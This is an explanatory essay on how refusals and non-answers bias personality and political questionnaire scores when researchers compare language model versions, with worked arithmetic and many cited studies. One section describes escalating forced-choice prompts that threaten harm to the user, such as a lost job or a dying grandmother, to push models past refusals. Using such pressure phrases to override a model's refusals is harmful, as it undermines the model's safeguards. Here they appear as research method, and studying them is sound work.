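# Refusals and Non-Answers When Comparing Questionnaire Scores Across Language Model Versions

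## How a questionnaire score is made, and what a declined item does to it

Psychologists and pollsters use questionnaires to measure personality, moral outlook and political opinion. A person rates a list of statements, and a scorer turns the ratings into a number. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers keep releasing new versions of these models (a version here is one dated release). Giving an old and a new version the same questionnaire is a natural way to look for changes in a model's politics or character. But models often decline to answer, and two versions may decline different items, so a difference in scores may not reflect such a change.

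In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, instructing each to pick the best single option. The answer rate, meaning the share of questions that got a direct answer, fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. On a question about the future importance of the United States in the world, the March version chose the option that the country would matter less, while the June version called the question subjective and replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

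These figures don't show whether GPT-4's opinions changed. The March version answered about 1,470 questions and the June version about 333, so more than 1,100 March answers have no June answer to compare them with. Had the June version answered those questions, it might have repeated every March answer or reversed every one, and its answer rate of 22.1% is consistent with either. The 333 questions it did answer allow some comparison, but they aren't a random sample. Chen and colleagues also measured mismatches, the share of questions on which two versions' answers differ, but this doesn't help with GPT-4 because a question that only one version answered presumably counts as a mismatch whatever the other would have picked. Some of the drop may not be due to unwillingness, since the June version had also become much worse at putting its answers in a requested format.

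GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by contrast answered almost every question in both months, yet 27% of its answers changed. To see how much of this was noise, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June one, so most of the 27% is a real difference between versions, and missing answers can't explain it. The 27% doesn't show which way the answers moved, and if as many moved left as right, an average score would stay the same.

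### From ratings to a score

A questionnaire is made up of items, each one question or statement. On a rating-scale item, the respondent picks one of several ordered options, usually running from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and each option stands for a number. A single rating carries little information, so a scorer combines many of them, on the theory that together they reflect a trait, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large language model psychometrics* as an enduring tendency rather than a passing state. When they apply the term to a model, they mean only a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about a mind behind it.

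The Big Five Inventory–2, by the psychologists Christopher Soto and Oliver John, is a typical questionnaire. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* lists its five traits as Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness. Each trait has twelve short phrases, and respondents rate how well each phrase describes them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). On the form that UC San Diego hosts, item 56 is "Shows a lot of Enthusiasm" and item 51 is "Prefers to have others take charge". Both belong to Extraversion, but item 51 is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with it lowers the score. Before averaging the ratings, the scorer subtracts the rating for item 51 from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2.

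Half the items on each scale are reverse-scored because some respondents tend to agree with any statement. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that this tendency cancels out of the average when there are equal numbers of forward and reversed items. Refusals can undo the cancelling. For example, if a model rates every phrase 4, then on the twelve Extraversion items six ratings stay at 4, six flip to 2, and the average is 3, the middle of the rating scale. If the next version also rates everything 4 but declines four of the reversed items, the average over the remaining eight is 3.5. The new version looks half a point more extraverted even though it gives the same rating as before to every item it answers.

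Researchers who study political bias have mostly relied on a cruder instrument, the Political Compass Test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Fourteen concern the economy and 18 personal social values, but only five concern religion and six sex. There are four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. A weighted sum of the choices places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. A model that declines everything about religion and sex leaves 11 of the 62 propositions unanswered, presumably almost all of them from the social axis. A model that habitually disclaims opinions can choose 3 on the BFI-2 form, which is labelled "Neutral; no opinion", and get a scored answer.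 The Political Compass has no such option, so the same habit leaves the item unanswered.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its 30 items ask how relevant a consideration is to moral judgement, and half ask for agreement with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". On the self-scoring form in *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), the respondent adds up six ratings for each foundation, for a total between 0 and 30. A blank adds nothing to the total, so it counts the same as the lowest possible rating. The form gives 16.5 as the average politically moderate American's total for authority, or 2.75 per item. A model that matched this average and then declined two of the six items would score about 11. According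 to the same form, liberals score much lower than moderates on loyalty, authority and purity, so the model would seem to have moved left. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* instead averages the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, and a blank distorts an average differently.

The arithmetic of an average is simple enough to write out. Number the items of a scale from 1 to n. Let rᵢ be the rating of item i, after flipping the reversed ones, and let aᵢ be 1 if the version gave a usable rating for that item and 0 if it did not. Then:

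score = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The a's appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the score is an average over answered items only. It therefore depends on which items a version answered as well as on how it rated them. Some software hides this by filling in the missing ratings. The routine *score_bfi*, for instance, replaces missing BFI-2 ratings with the person's own average on the scale, up to a default limit of 20% missing, but this gives exactly the same score as the formula.

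Here is an invented scale of ten items, on which an older version answers everything and two possible successors decline items 7 to 10:

| | Items 1–3 | Items 4–5 | Item 6 | Items 7–10 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older version | 4 each | 4 each | 2 | 2 each | 3.00 |
| Successor A | 4 each | 4 each | 2 | declined | 3.67 |
| Successor B | 4 each | 2 each | 2 | declined | 3.00 |

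Successor A's score rises by two thirds of a point, even though its answers are unchanged on every item it answered. Successor B reversed its position on two items, but its score is the same as the older version's. On items 1 to 6, which all three versions answered, the older version and Successor A both average 3.67, and Successor B averages less. This comparison doesn't show how either successor would have answered items 7 to 10.

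Researchers who study people have the same problem, usually on a smaller scale. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, patients were not given seven of the 44 items of the older Big Five Inventory at the six-month follow-up because of an administrator's error. For the follow-up analyses, the researchers rescored the questionnaires from every date without those seven items, so that each comparison used the same questions.

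### Why one version declines more than another

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then post-trained on smaller sets of examples and human feedback. Instruction tuning, one part of post-training, teaches the model to do what a prompt asks, including picking an option from a list. Safety training teaches it to decline some requests, and can also lead it to decline questions that are merely contested. The developer also decides whether the model should voice opinions at all. Instruction tuning makes the model more likely to answer a survey item, while safety training and the developer's policy on opinions often make it less likely to, and the developer can change this balance in any update.

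Outsiders mostly have to guess which of these changed. Chen and colleagues also gave the same versions 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March 2023 and 5% in June. The researchers thought a stronger safety layer was the likely cause. That would fit the steep drop in answers to the opinion poll, though GPT-3.5's direct answers rose from 2% to 8% over the same months.

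Mistral 7B, a small open model, is a milder example that two teams tested. Röttger and colleagues gave models the Political Compass propositions with the four options but didn't tell them they had to choose one. Version 0.1 gave a valid answer to 75.8% of the propositions and version 0.2 to 71.0%. *My Answer is C* (2024), which used survey questions, also found that version 0.1 refused less often than version 0.2. It found large differences within a single release too. Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused 51.4% of the time in its smallest size, with 7 billion parameters, and less than 10% in its largest, with 70 billion. Comparing versions of different sizes therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of version.

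Those models are old now, and many later ones answer most of what researchers ask them, but refusal rates still vary widely. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) covers 72 models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. The researchers dropped only four for refusing more than a quarter of the items, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. On questions from Swiss referendums, refusal also depended on the wording and the language, so an answer rate should be reported for a version and a prompt together. Gemini declined 98% of the votes when the researchers described them briefly in German, and 13% when they supplied the full context.

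Refusals are much less of a problem with factual questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical knowledge in nine languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions (about 16 of 3,600 responses) and its later GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% (about 2). The researchers warn that even gaps this small may reflect the provider's policies as well as the model's behaviour. This is a greater concern for opinion questions, because a provider can add or remove a filter in front of a model without retraining it.

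### Three ways for an answer to go missing

How much harm the gaps do depends on why they occur. The standard classification of reasons has three categories and builds on a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper did not contain the phrase "missing completely at random", and that later writers have used "missing at random" sometimes for only the pattern of gaps that occurred and sometimes for every pattern that could have occurred.

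Answers are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap doesn't depend on any of the answers, including the missing ones. For example, if the connection to a developer's server fails on one request in fifty, the content of the items doesn't affect which ones go unanswered. The average over the remaining items is a little noisier, but no more likely to be too high than too low.

Answers are called missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on things the researcher has on record. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), several models filled in a questionnaire on a sensitive subject while playing 627 personas with stated ages, schooling and religiosity. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refused at least once in three runs for 107 of the personas. It refused more often when the persona was 15 to 18 years old, had not finished high school or was very religious. These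 refusals are hardly random in the everyday sense, but the researchers wrote those characteristics into the prompt and can compare personas that share them. Calling the refusals missing at random assumes that, among such personas, refusing has no further connection with the answer the model would have given.

The third kind is missing not at random, where the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. The usual human example, given in *Principled missing data methods for researchers* (Dong and Peng, 2013), is high earners who don't report their income. Suppose a developer trains the new version of a model to avoid taking sides, and it now declines exactly those items on which it would otherwise have chosen "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Only the milder ratings remain, so the average moves towards the middle of the scale, and a reader concludes that the model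 has become more moderate.

Whether answers are missing at random or missing not at random can depend on what data the researcher has. Dong and Peng imagine a calculus course in which students with low scores on a first test drop out before the second. The missing second scores are missing at random if the researcher has the first scores, and not at random otherwise. An older version's ratings can sometimes serve the same purpose as the first scores. If the new version tends to decline items that the old one rated at the extremes, and its refusals depend on nothing else, then its missing answers are missing at random given the old ratings. The researcher cannot confirm that the refusals depend on nothing else, because, as Dong and Peng point out, nobody can test for missingness at random from the observed answers alone.

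Researchers can check indirectly whether items are missing not at random. *Identifying type and determinants of missing items in quality of life questionnaires*, a study of a French health survey, classed an item this way when missing answers to it were associated with respondents' scores on the rest of the same scale. This works because people's answers within a scale are closely correlated, which isn't always true of models. *Behavioral Coherence* excluded Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT from its main analyses partly because the model's answers on one subscale were not consistent enough (a Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, of 0.52 against a required 0.70).

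A scorer who averages only the answered items in effect assumes that the gaps are completely at random, which *Surveys in clinical research* calls "often an oversimplified assumption in practice". Researchers also disagree about how much missing data is harmless. Dong and Peng cite one author who considers 5% or less harmless, another who expects bias above 10%, and two others who think the reason for the gaps matters more than their number. One declined item on a twelve-item scale is already 8%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did not answer 78% of its poll questions. If the one refusal that Chen and colleagues print is typical, it declined because the questions asked for an opinion, which is hard to reconcile with gaps that fall completely at random.

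## Deciding whether declining counts as part of the disposition

Suppose a researcher gives two versions of a model the Political Compass Test proposition "The rich are too highly taxed" ten times each, along with the test's four ratings. The older version picks "disagree" all ten times. The newer one picks "disagree" twice, and the other eight times it replies that, as an AI, it has no opinion on taxes. Whether the model's disposition has changed depends on what the researcher wanted to know, and there are at least four possibilities.

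| What the comparison is after | How it treats a declined item | Older version | Newer version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default behaviour | As a result like any other | 10 disagree | 2 disagree, 8 decline |
| Stance when the model answers | As irrelevant | Disagree | Disagree |
| Would-be answer, if the model had to choose | As missing data | Disagree | Unknown 8 times in 10 |
| Tendency to decline | As the thing to measure | 0% | 80% |

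Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude defines default behaviours as what Claude does without specific instructions. By that definition, the newer version's default has plainly changed here. But defaults depend on the setting. Businesses building on Claude can switch some of them off, including giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. Defaults can also vary with the user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in most of which the user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 engaged with every user and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma 4 refused practically everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else.

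If the researcher only wants to know the model's stance when it answers, an average over answered items measures this, and the newer version hasn't moved. But two versions may answer in quite different situations. Timoneda also compared two releases of xAI's Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. The average position stayed flat, so comparing averages would have missed the change.

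The would-be answer is the rating the model would have given if it had to give one. The eight refusals are missing data in the statistical sense only if this answer is what we want to measure. Techniques such as filling in the missing ratings, or calculating the highest and lowest possible scores, assume that a would-be answer exists.

The tendency to decline can be a trait if it holds across topics and settings, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *MillStone* (2025) asked models for their positions on controversial issues, 90 times per issue. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues, 17.8% of the total. The paper suggests that Anthropic may have trained it to decline questions about its political views, which would make the tendency fairly general. But in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models opted out under different conditions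 from one replicated study to the next, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash showed no clear family pattern. An 80% refusal rate on one tax item is therefore weak evidence of how often that version would decline elsewhere.

### What a refusal might mean

Many studies of models' politics use forced choice, in which the prompt tells the model it must pick one of the listed ratings, to get the answer it would give if it didn't decline. Röttger and colleagues object that a side the model takes only when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about it. They put more weight on defaults because developers deliberately train them, so there is at least something for an evaluation to measure. On this view, the newer version's disposition on the tax item is to decline.

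The best reply is that users and programs routinely force models to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, asked GPT-4 for its opinion on the 62 Political Compass propositions. It refused in 52 cases and gave a direct response in five. When they forced it to pick a multiple-choice option, it responded directly about 80% of the time. They guess that OpenAI tuned its models to follow format instructions closely because other software depends on the output. Someone building a tool that sorts tax proposals into "agree" and "disagree" will therefore get forced answers and has good reason to want to know them. I think this reply works, but it only shows how the model answers when forced. It doesn't show that the model already had the same answer when it declined.

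Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024), in *PRISM*, make that stronger claim. They say that developers have trained models to hide their positions, and that researchers should look for those positions indirectly. They had 21 models write essays on the Political Compass propositions, and used another model to rate how far each essay agreed with its proposition. The models refused 13% of the time when asked directly and 1% when asked for an essay. They conclude that essays give a more accurate estimate of a model's leanings, though they have no independent measure to check it against.

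Their results differ a lot between models. Asked directly, GPT-4 refused 29% of the propositions and gave neutral responses to another 34%, but it refused none of the essays and only 4% of them were neutral. GPT-4 therefore seems to have positions that direct questions don't bring out. Claude 2.1 refused 83% of the direct questions and only 1% of the essays, but 52% of its essays were neutral, so the indirect method found a leaning on fewer than half of the propositions. However, GPT-4's willingness to argue against lower taxes for the rich may reflect skill at writing essays more than a hidden view, because it would argue for a wide range of political positions when the researchers assigned it a role.

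Developers' accounts of training give the concealment argument some support. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained models since early 2024. According to one of them, Claude is generally happy to offer opinions, but on subjects such as abortion and gun control it discusses different perspectives without taking sides, because it isn't its place to offer a view. This reason for reticence doesn't depend on Claude having no view. But Anthropic wrote the trait and rewarded responses that fitted it, so the wording is evidence about the company's policy, not about any opinion Claude may be withholding.

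Other researchers treat refusal as neutral, or as close to neutral as a model can get. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of eight techniques for approximating neutrality, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) accepts it as a potentially valid form of neutrality. But Fisher and colleagues add that taking no position is itself political because it implicitly favours the stronger side. On the tax item, refusing would therefore help whichever side is currently stronger in the tax debate.

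That may be true of a refusal's effects, but it doesn't help a scorer much. The same refusal would favour high taxes in one country and low taxes in another, so the scorer can't tell which way to move the score. A pattern of refusals can have a direction, though. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters would see the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. A researcher could check the tax item similarly by also asking about "The rich are not taxed enough". A version that declines both items is at least consistent, but one that declines the first and agrees with the second favours one side.

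Developers don't agree on this either. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own, and also when it declines to engage with a political question without a valid justification. A balanced discussion of taxing the rich would not count as bias under this definition, but on a questionnaire it is a hedge (a response that discusses the item without choosing a rating), so the item goes unscored. Published refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Anthropic reports rates of 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its test consists mostly of requests for essays, stories and analyses, and a refusal there means not helping. Timoneda also counts responses that engage without taking a position. A model can therefore have a very low refusal rate by Anthropic's measure and still decline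 most of a political questionnaire.

The remaining possibility is that the model is right when it says it has no opinions. Röttger and colleagues found a statement of this kind in 95% of the invalid answers they annotated. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has clearly defined what a chatbot's "opinion" would be, since the answers depend so heavily on the prompt. If the model has no opinions, "I have no opinion on taxes" is correct, and a researcher who fills in a rating for it is inventing an opinion.

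A model's disclaimer that it has no political opinions is poor evidence that it has none. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI had said that the workers who fine-tune ChatGPT train it to refuse to express opinions on controversial political questions. A model trained this way would produce the disclaimer whether or not it had a steady leaning on taxes. On Timoneda's control topic, pineapple on pizza, every system accommodated the user's taste, and Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy and not a missing capacity. This shows that the systems can take positions when their training allows it, but not that they have any of their own, because a system that agrees with whoever asks about pizza has no fixed view of pizza.

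### What survey researchers make of "don't know"

Pollsters face a similar problem with people who say "don't know". In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. He argued that many respondents had no real opinion and were choosing more or less at random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises the later research on these "non-attitudes", which don't predict behaviour, correlate with related attitudes, or stay consistent over time. People offer them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. If Converse was right, forcing people to choose produces opinions they didn't have, which is close to what Röttger and colleagues say about models.

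Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that people who choose "no opinion" on a survey may still have one. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), they ran nine experiments that compared questions with and without that option. It appealed most to less educated respondents, people near the end of a long survey and people making little effort. Leaving it out didn't make answers less consistent over time, so at least some of the people who chose it probably had opinions but didn't want to make the effort to report them.

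Adam Berinsky's *Silent Voices* (2004) examines the bias that non-answers introduce. He estimated what people who said "don't know" would have answered from the answers of similar people. On racial integration, he concluded that some opponents concealed their views by saying "don't know", so polls overstated support. On welfare policy, people who gave no answer would disproportionately have favoured more generous programmes. The direction of the bias differed by topic, which is a good reason not to apply one correction to a whole questionnaire.

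The analogy between human respondents and models is useful but limited in several ways. People rarely decline many questions. In the European Social Survey data used by *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), the median respondent answered all 47 value questions. The two questions people declined most asked for their position on the left-right scale (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). At least one model refused each of these completely, so people and models seem to decline some of the same questions. But a model version can decline most of a questionnaire, and a correction that works when a few percent of answers are missing may fail when most are.

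People also decline because they are tired or worried about what the interviewer will think, while a model's refusals come largely from its developer's training and filters, which apply in every conversation. If ten people decline the tax item, they have made ten separate decisions, whereas ten refusals by one version are more like one decision observed ten times. Asking that version more often gives a better estimate of how often it declines, but doesn't help estimate what it would otherwise have said.

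Berinsky's method also needs similar respondents who did answer. For the newer version, the obvious candidate is the older one, which disagreed with the tax item all ten times. But filling in "disagree" assumes the two versions are similar, which is what the comparison is meant to test. Researchers also can't check their estimates against an election, as pollsters sometimes can.

### Whether there is an answer it would have given

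Suppose the newer version had declined all ten times. If the provider has put a filter in front of the model, the answer it would have given is easy to define as the same model's output with the filter switched off. If the refusal comes from training, there is no unrestrained model underneath to test. Researchers have only the model's responses to other prompts, and each way of forcing a choice may produce a different answer.

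I think a model that declines an item still has a would-be answer, for scoring purposes, when different reasonable ways of getting it to choose produce the same choice. Röttger and colleagues describe models as falling somewhere between a stable persona and a mixture of possible characters. The models they tested gave the same opinion on some propositions however they were prompted, but on others their opinions varied more like draws from a distribution. It is therefore best to judge item by item whether a would-be answer exists.

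Survey research on non-attitudes suggests ways to test whether a forced answer reflects an underlying disposition. A researcher can reword the tax item and reorder the ratings to see whether the answer stays at "disagree". They can also check whether it fits the model's answers on related items, such as whether people with more money should have access to better medical care. A third check is to ask for practical help, such as advice on a tax reform, and see whether the response leans the same way. Repeating the identical prompt is a weak test, because a model run at its most deterministic setting will usually give the same answer whether or not it reflects an underlying disposition.

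*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The study asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the models had to choose in both parts, the rankings often agreed poorly with those choices. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B-Instruct, the correlation was about 0.2. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. With those answers excluded, LLaMA's correlation rose to about 0.7.

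The results suggest that many of the forced choices on abstract questions were close to noise, while the preferences that models volunteered carried over to the dilemmas. This supports Röttger and colleagues, though it also means that forced choices in the dilemmas were informative. I wouldn't rely on these results too heavily for the tax item, because "depends" is a different response from a refusal that a developer has trained into a model, and a model could decline every political question and still have quite steady leanings on taxes. Adding the neutral options may also have changed some of the remaining choices.

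If the newer version's forced answers stay consistent under these checks, it's reasonable to treat its refusals as missing data and estimate the ratings. If the answers vary between "agree" and "disagree", there is no underlying rating to estimate, and even a sophisticated imputation method would produce a meaningless value. The versions can still be compared on their default behaviour and their tendency to decline.

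### Items about the respondent

All of this assumes that the item makes sense for a model. "The rich are too highly taxed" does, since it is about taxes. Personality items such as "I am talkative" are about the respondent, and a model may decline them because they describe a life it doesn't have. A chatbot has no true rating for a statement about sleeping badly, just as an unmarried person has no true answer to a question about a spouse. Survey researchers code such a response as "not applicable" and don't guess the missing value.

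"I am talkative" is a less clear case. It could mean enjoying company, which presumably doesn't apply to a model, or producing a lot of words, which certainly can. A researcher who means the second can ask whether the model tends to give long responses and also measure their length directly, whereas policy items have no such measure. If a newer version declines "I am talkative" but its responses are as long as before, the change is in how it describes itself. I would remove the items that clearly don't apply from both versions' scores, and choose them before seeing which items each version declined.

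Sometimes a model refuses the role it was assigned, not the questionnaire items. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model refused to fill in an 18-item questionnaire as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, objecting that it was no such accountant. It answered all 18 items under the other three identities, so this shouldn't be counted as a refusal of the items. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, declined a worldview survey because it would have had to defend positions on deeply contested questions as though it had the grounds to be confident. That reason doesn't depend on being an AI, and a careful person could give it too. The survey's questions about political and economic systems also apply to a model as much as the tax item does.

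## Wording the request: open prompts, opt-out options and forced choice

Sending two model versions the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same words can get ratings from one version and refusals from the next. Chen and colleagues told two GPT-4 snapshots to pick the best single option, and only the earlier one usually did.

Prompts differ mainly in how easily they let a model avoid answering. An open prompt asks for the model's opinion and lets it reply in any form, even if the prompt also lists the ratings. An opt-out option is a listed choice, such as "I prefer not to answer", that lets the model decline in the requested format. A forced-choice prompt requires the model to pick one of the ratings and includes no opt-out option.

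### Five prompts and ten models

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of these had used prompts meant to make the model choose, often without publishing the exact words. To measure how much such wording matters, they put the test's 62 propositions to ten models in January 2024, using five prompts. Prompt 1 asked for the model's opinion of one proposition and listed the four ratings. Prompt 2 added "Only answer with the label", and prompt 3 also told the model that it had to pick one of the four options. Prompt 4 added that the user would lose their job if it didn't, and prompt 5 that the user's grandmother would also die. The table gives the share of propositions that got a valid answer.

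| Model | Prompt 1 (nothing added) | Prompts 2 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% with all four |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Highest with prompt 2 |
| Zephyr 7B (built on Mistral) | 0% | Highest with prompt 2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, three sizes | 6.5% (7B) to 45.2% (13B) | Answered with 2 and 3, stopped with 4 and 5 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0% | At least 80.6%, rising with insistence |
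| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 1.6% (one answer) | At least 80.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0% | Few or none |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0% | Few or none, and the more resistant of the two |

The two GPT-3.5 versions gave one valid answer between them on the plain prompt, so a researcher can compare their ratings only by forcing a choice. Forcing a choice didn't help with GPT-4. The two Mistral versions' answer rates were about five points apart on the plain prompt, but when the prompt required a choice, the older version answered every question and the newer one didn't. The gap between two versions' answer rates depends on the prompt as well as on the versions.

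Pressing a model harder to answer can also have the opposite effect, as it did with Llama 2. If a researcher keeps increasing the pressure until a version that tends to refuse gives an answer, the other version may stop answering.

The researchers in *My Answer is C* varied the strictness of the instruction without any threats. They gave six models 414 questions on public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. The loosest instruction told the model to select one of the listed options, and stricter ones told it to give only a letter or to start with one. They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled, and counted a refusal when the model declined in its own words or picked the survey's "Refused" option. Five of the six models refused most often under the loosest instruction. The exception was the smallest Llama 2 Chat, the model with the 51.4% refusal rate mentioned earlier.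 (The paper prints the same figure for this model's result on a different measure, so one of the two may be a slip, but the text also puts its refusal rate at over 50%.)

The researchers thought stronger safety guardrails were probably why Mistral v0.2 refused more often than v0.1. That is plausible, but refusal rates also changed with the instruction, so a single figure for how much more cautious v0.2 is would be misleading.

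Some researchers avoid refusals by ignoring the written response. They look at the probabilities that the model gives to each option letter as its first word, and record the most likely letter as its answer. This has the same effect as forced choice, because a version that would have written a refusal still gets a rating. For the smallest Llama 2, the most likely letter differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases, partly because some written answers were refusals. Two versions compared this way will both seem to answer every question, even if they often refuse when users ask.

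Forcing an answer can also hide a difference in how models behave by default. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, GPT-3.5 directly answered 24 of the 62 propositions when asked openly and GPT-4 answered five, but under forced choice the two models answered directly about equally often. A few months later, Röttger and colleagues got almost no answers from GPT-4 with any of their forcing prompts. The two teams may have used different wording or tested different snapshots, so neither result shows how GPT-4 in general responds to being forced.

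### What models from 2025 and 2026 do

Many current models choose when a prompt asks them to. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes to eight models in five question formats, five times each. The outcomes concerned the model itself, such as being shut down or losing its memory between conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so at least 98.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only 63.3% of the time. It refused 18.4% of requests and got the format wrong in another 14.7%.

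The rate of usable answers depended on the question format as well as the model. Across all eight models, questions asking how much of one outcome was worth how much of another got usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for questions that described the size of a cost in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused most of the Swiss political questionnaire described earlier, gave usable answers to 99.5% of Hung's questions. A version's answer rate on one questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to its answer rate on another.

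Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 from Nous Research, share the same pre-trained weights and differ only in post-training, so they are a bit like two versions of one model. Llama gave usable answers 91.1% of the time and Hermes 37.1%. Hermes rarely refused, but more than half its responses had the wrong format and about a third reached the limit on response length. A limit that suits one version can cut off another's answers mid-sentence. A researcher who counted every missing rating as a refusal would wrongly conclude that Hermes had become more reluctant to answer.

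Text that comes before an item in the prompt or conversation can also affect the response. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave no answer in one study when the prompt supplied no background information. The Claude Haiku 4.5 refusal in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* came after a dialogue that was still part of the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a study that put dozens of propositions in one prompt and also asked how an average Democrat and an average Republican would respond. When Colin Fraser reversed the order of the Democrat and the Republican, the model switched from mostly agreeing with Democrats to mostly agreeing with Republicans. It's safer to ask each item in a fresh conversation.

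### One version through two interfaces

Most people use a model through a website or an app, while researchers mostly use an API, which lets programs send requests directly. On a website, the developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The developer may also add filters or route some requests to a different variant of the model. The same version can therefore behave differently on a website than through an API.

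Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. The first was mainstream evolutionary biology, the second was a refuted theory of inheritance, and the third used real concepts from evolutionary biology to argue for ethnonationalism. No model refused to rate the first two. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the third in all 15 runs on the web, explaining that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility. Through the API, it gave the same claim a score of 25 in all 20 runs.

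OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February 2026, and otherwise gave an average rating of about 17. The refusals were intermittent even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, so sending each item only once can miss them.

These items ask about a scientific claim, not the model's own views, so the refusal rates don't carry over to a political questionnaire. But they do show how the interface can affect a comparison of versions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the claim 15 through the API, and Opus 4.6 rated it 15 on the web. A researcher who used only the API would report that both versions answered every time and that the newer one was more sceptical. A researcher who used only the web would report that Claude had stopped refusing. So would one who compared Opus 4.1 on the web with Opus 4.5 through the API, although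 Opus 4.1 never refused through the API.

GPT-5.2 Chat, the successor to GPT-5.1 Chat, refused none of its 20 runs and gave an average rating of 24.5. GPT-5.1 Chat's average of about 17 covers only the runs it answered, so the rise between versions compares those runs with all 20 of GPT-5.2 Chat's.

Answers on a website can also change while the model's version name stays the same. On the web, xAI's Grok 4 rated the ethnonationalist claim anywhere from 10 to 92 around the end of October 2025, but always from 70 to 75 in the second week of November. Its average through the API was 24.8 in both periods. xAI published nothing about a change, though Elon Musk had reposted a claim that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues could not establish what happened, or why the Claude and GPT refusals later disappeared.

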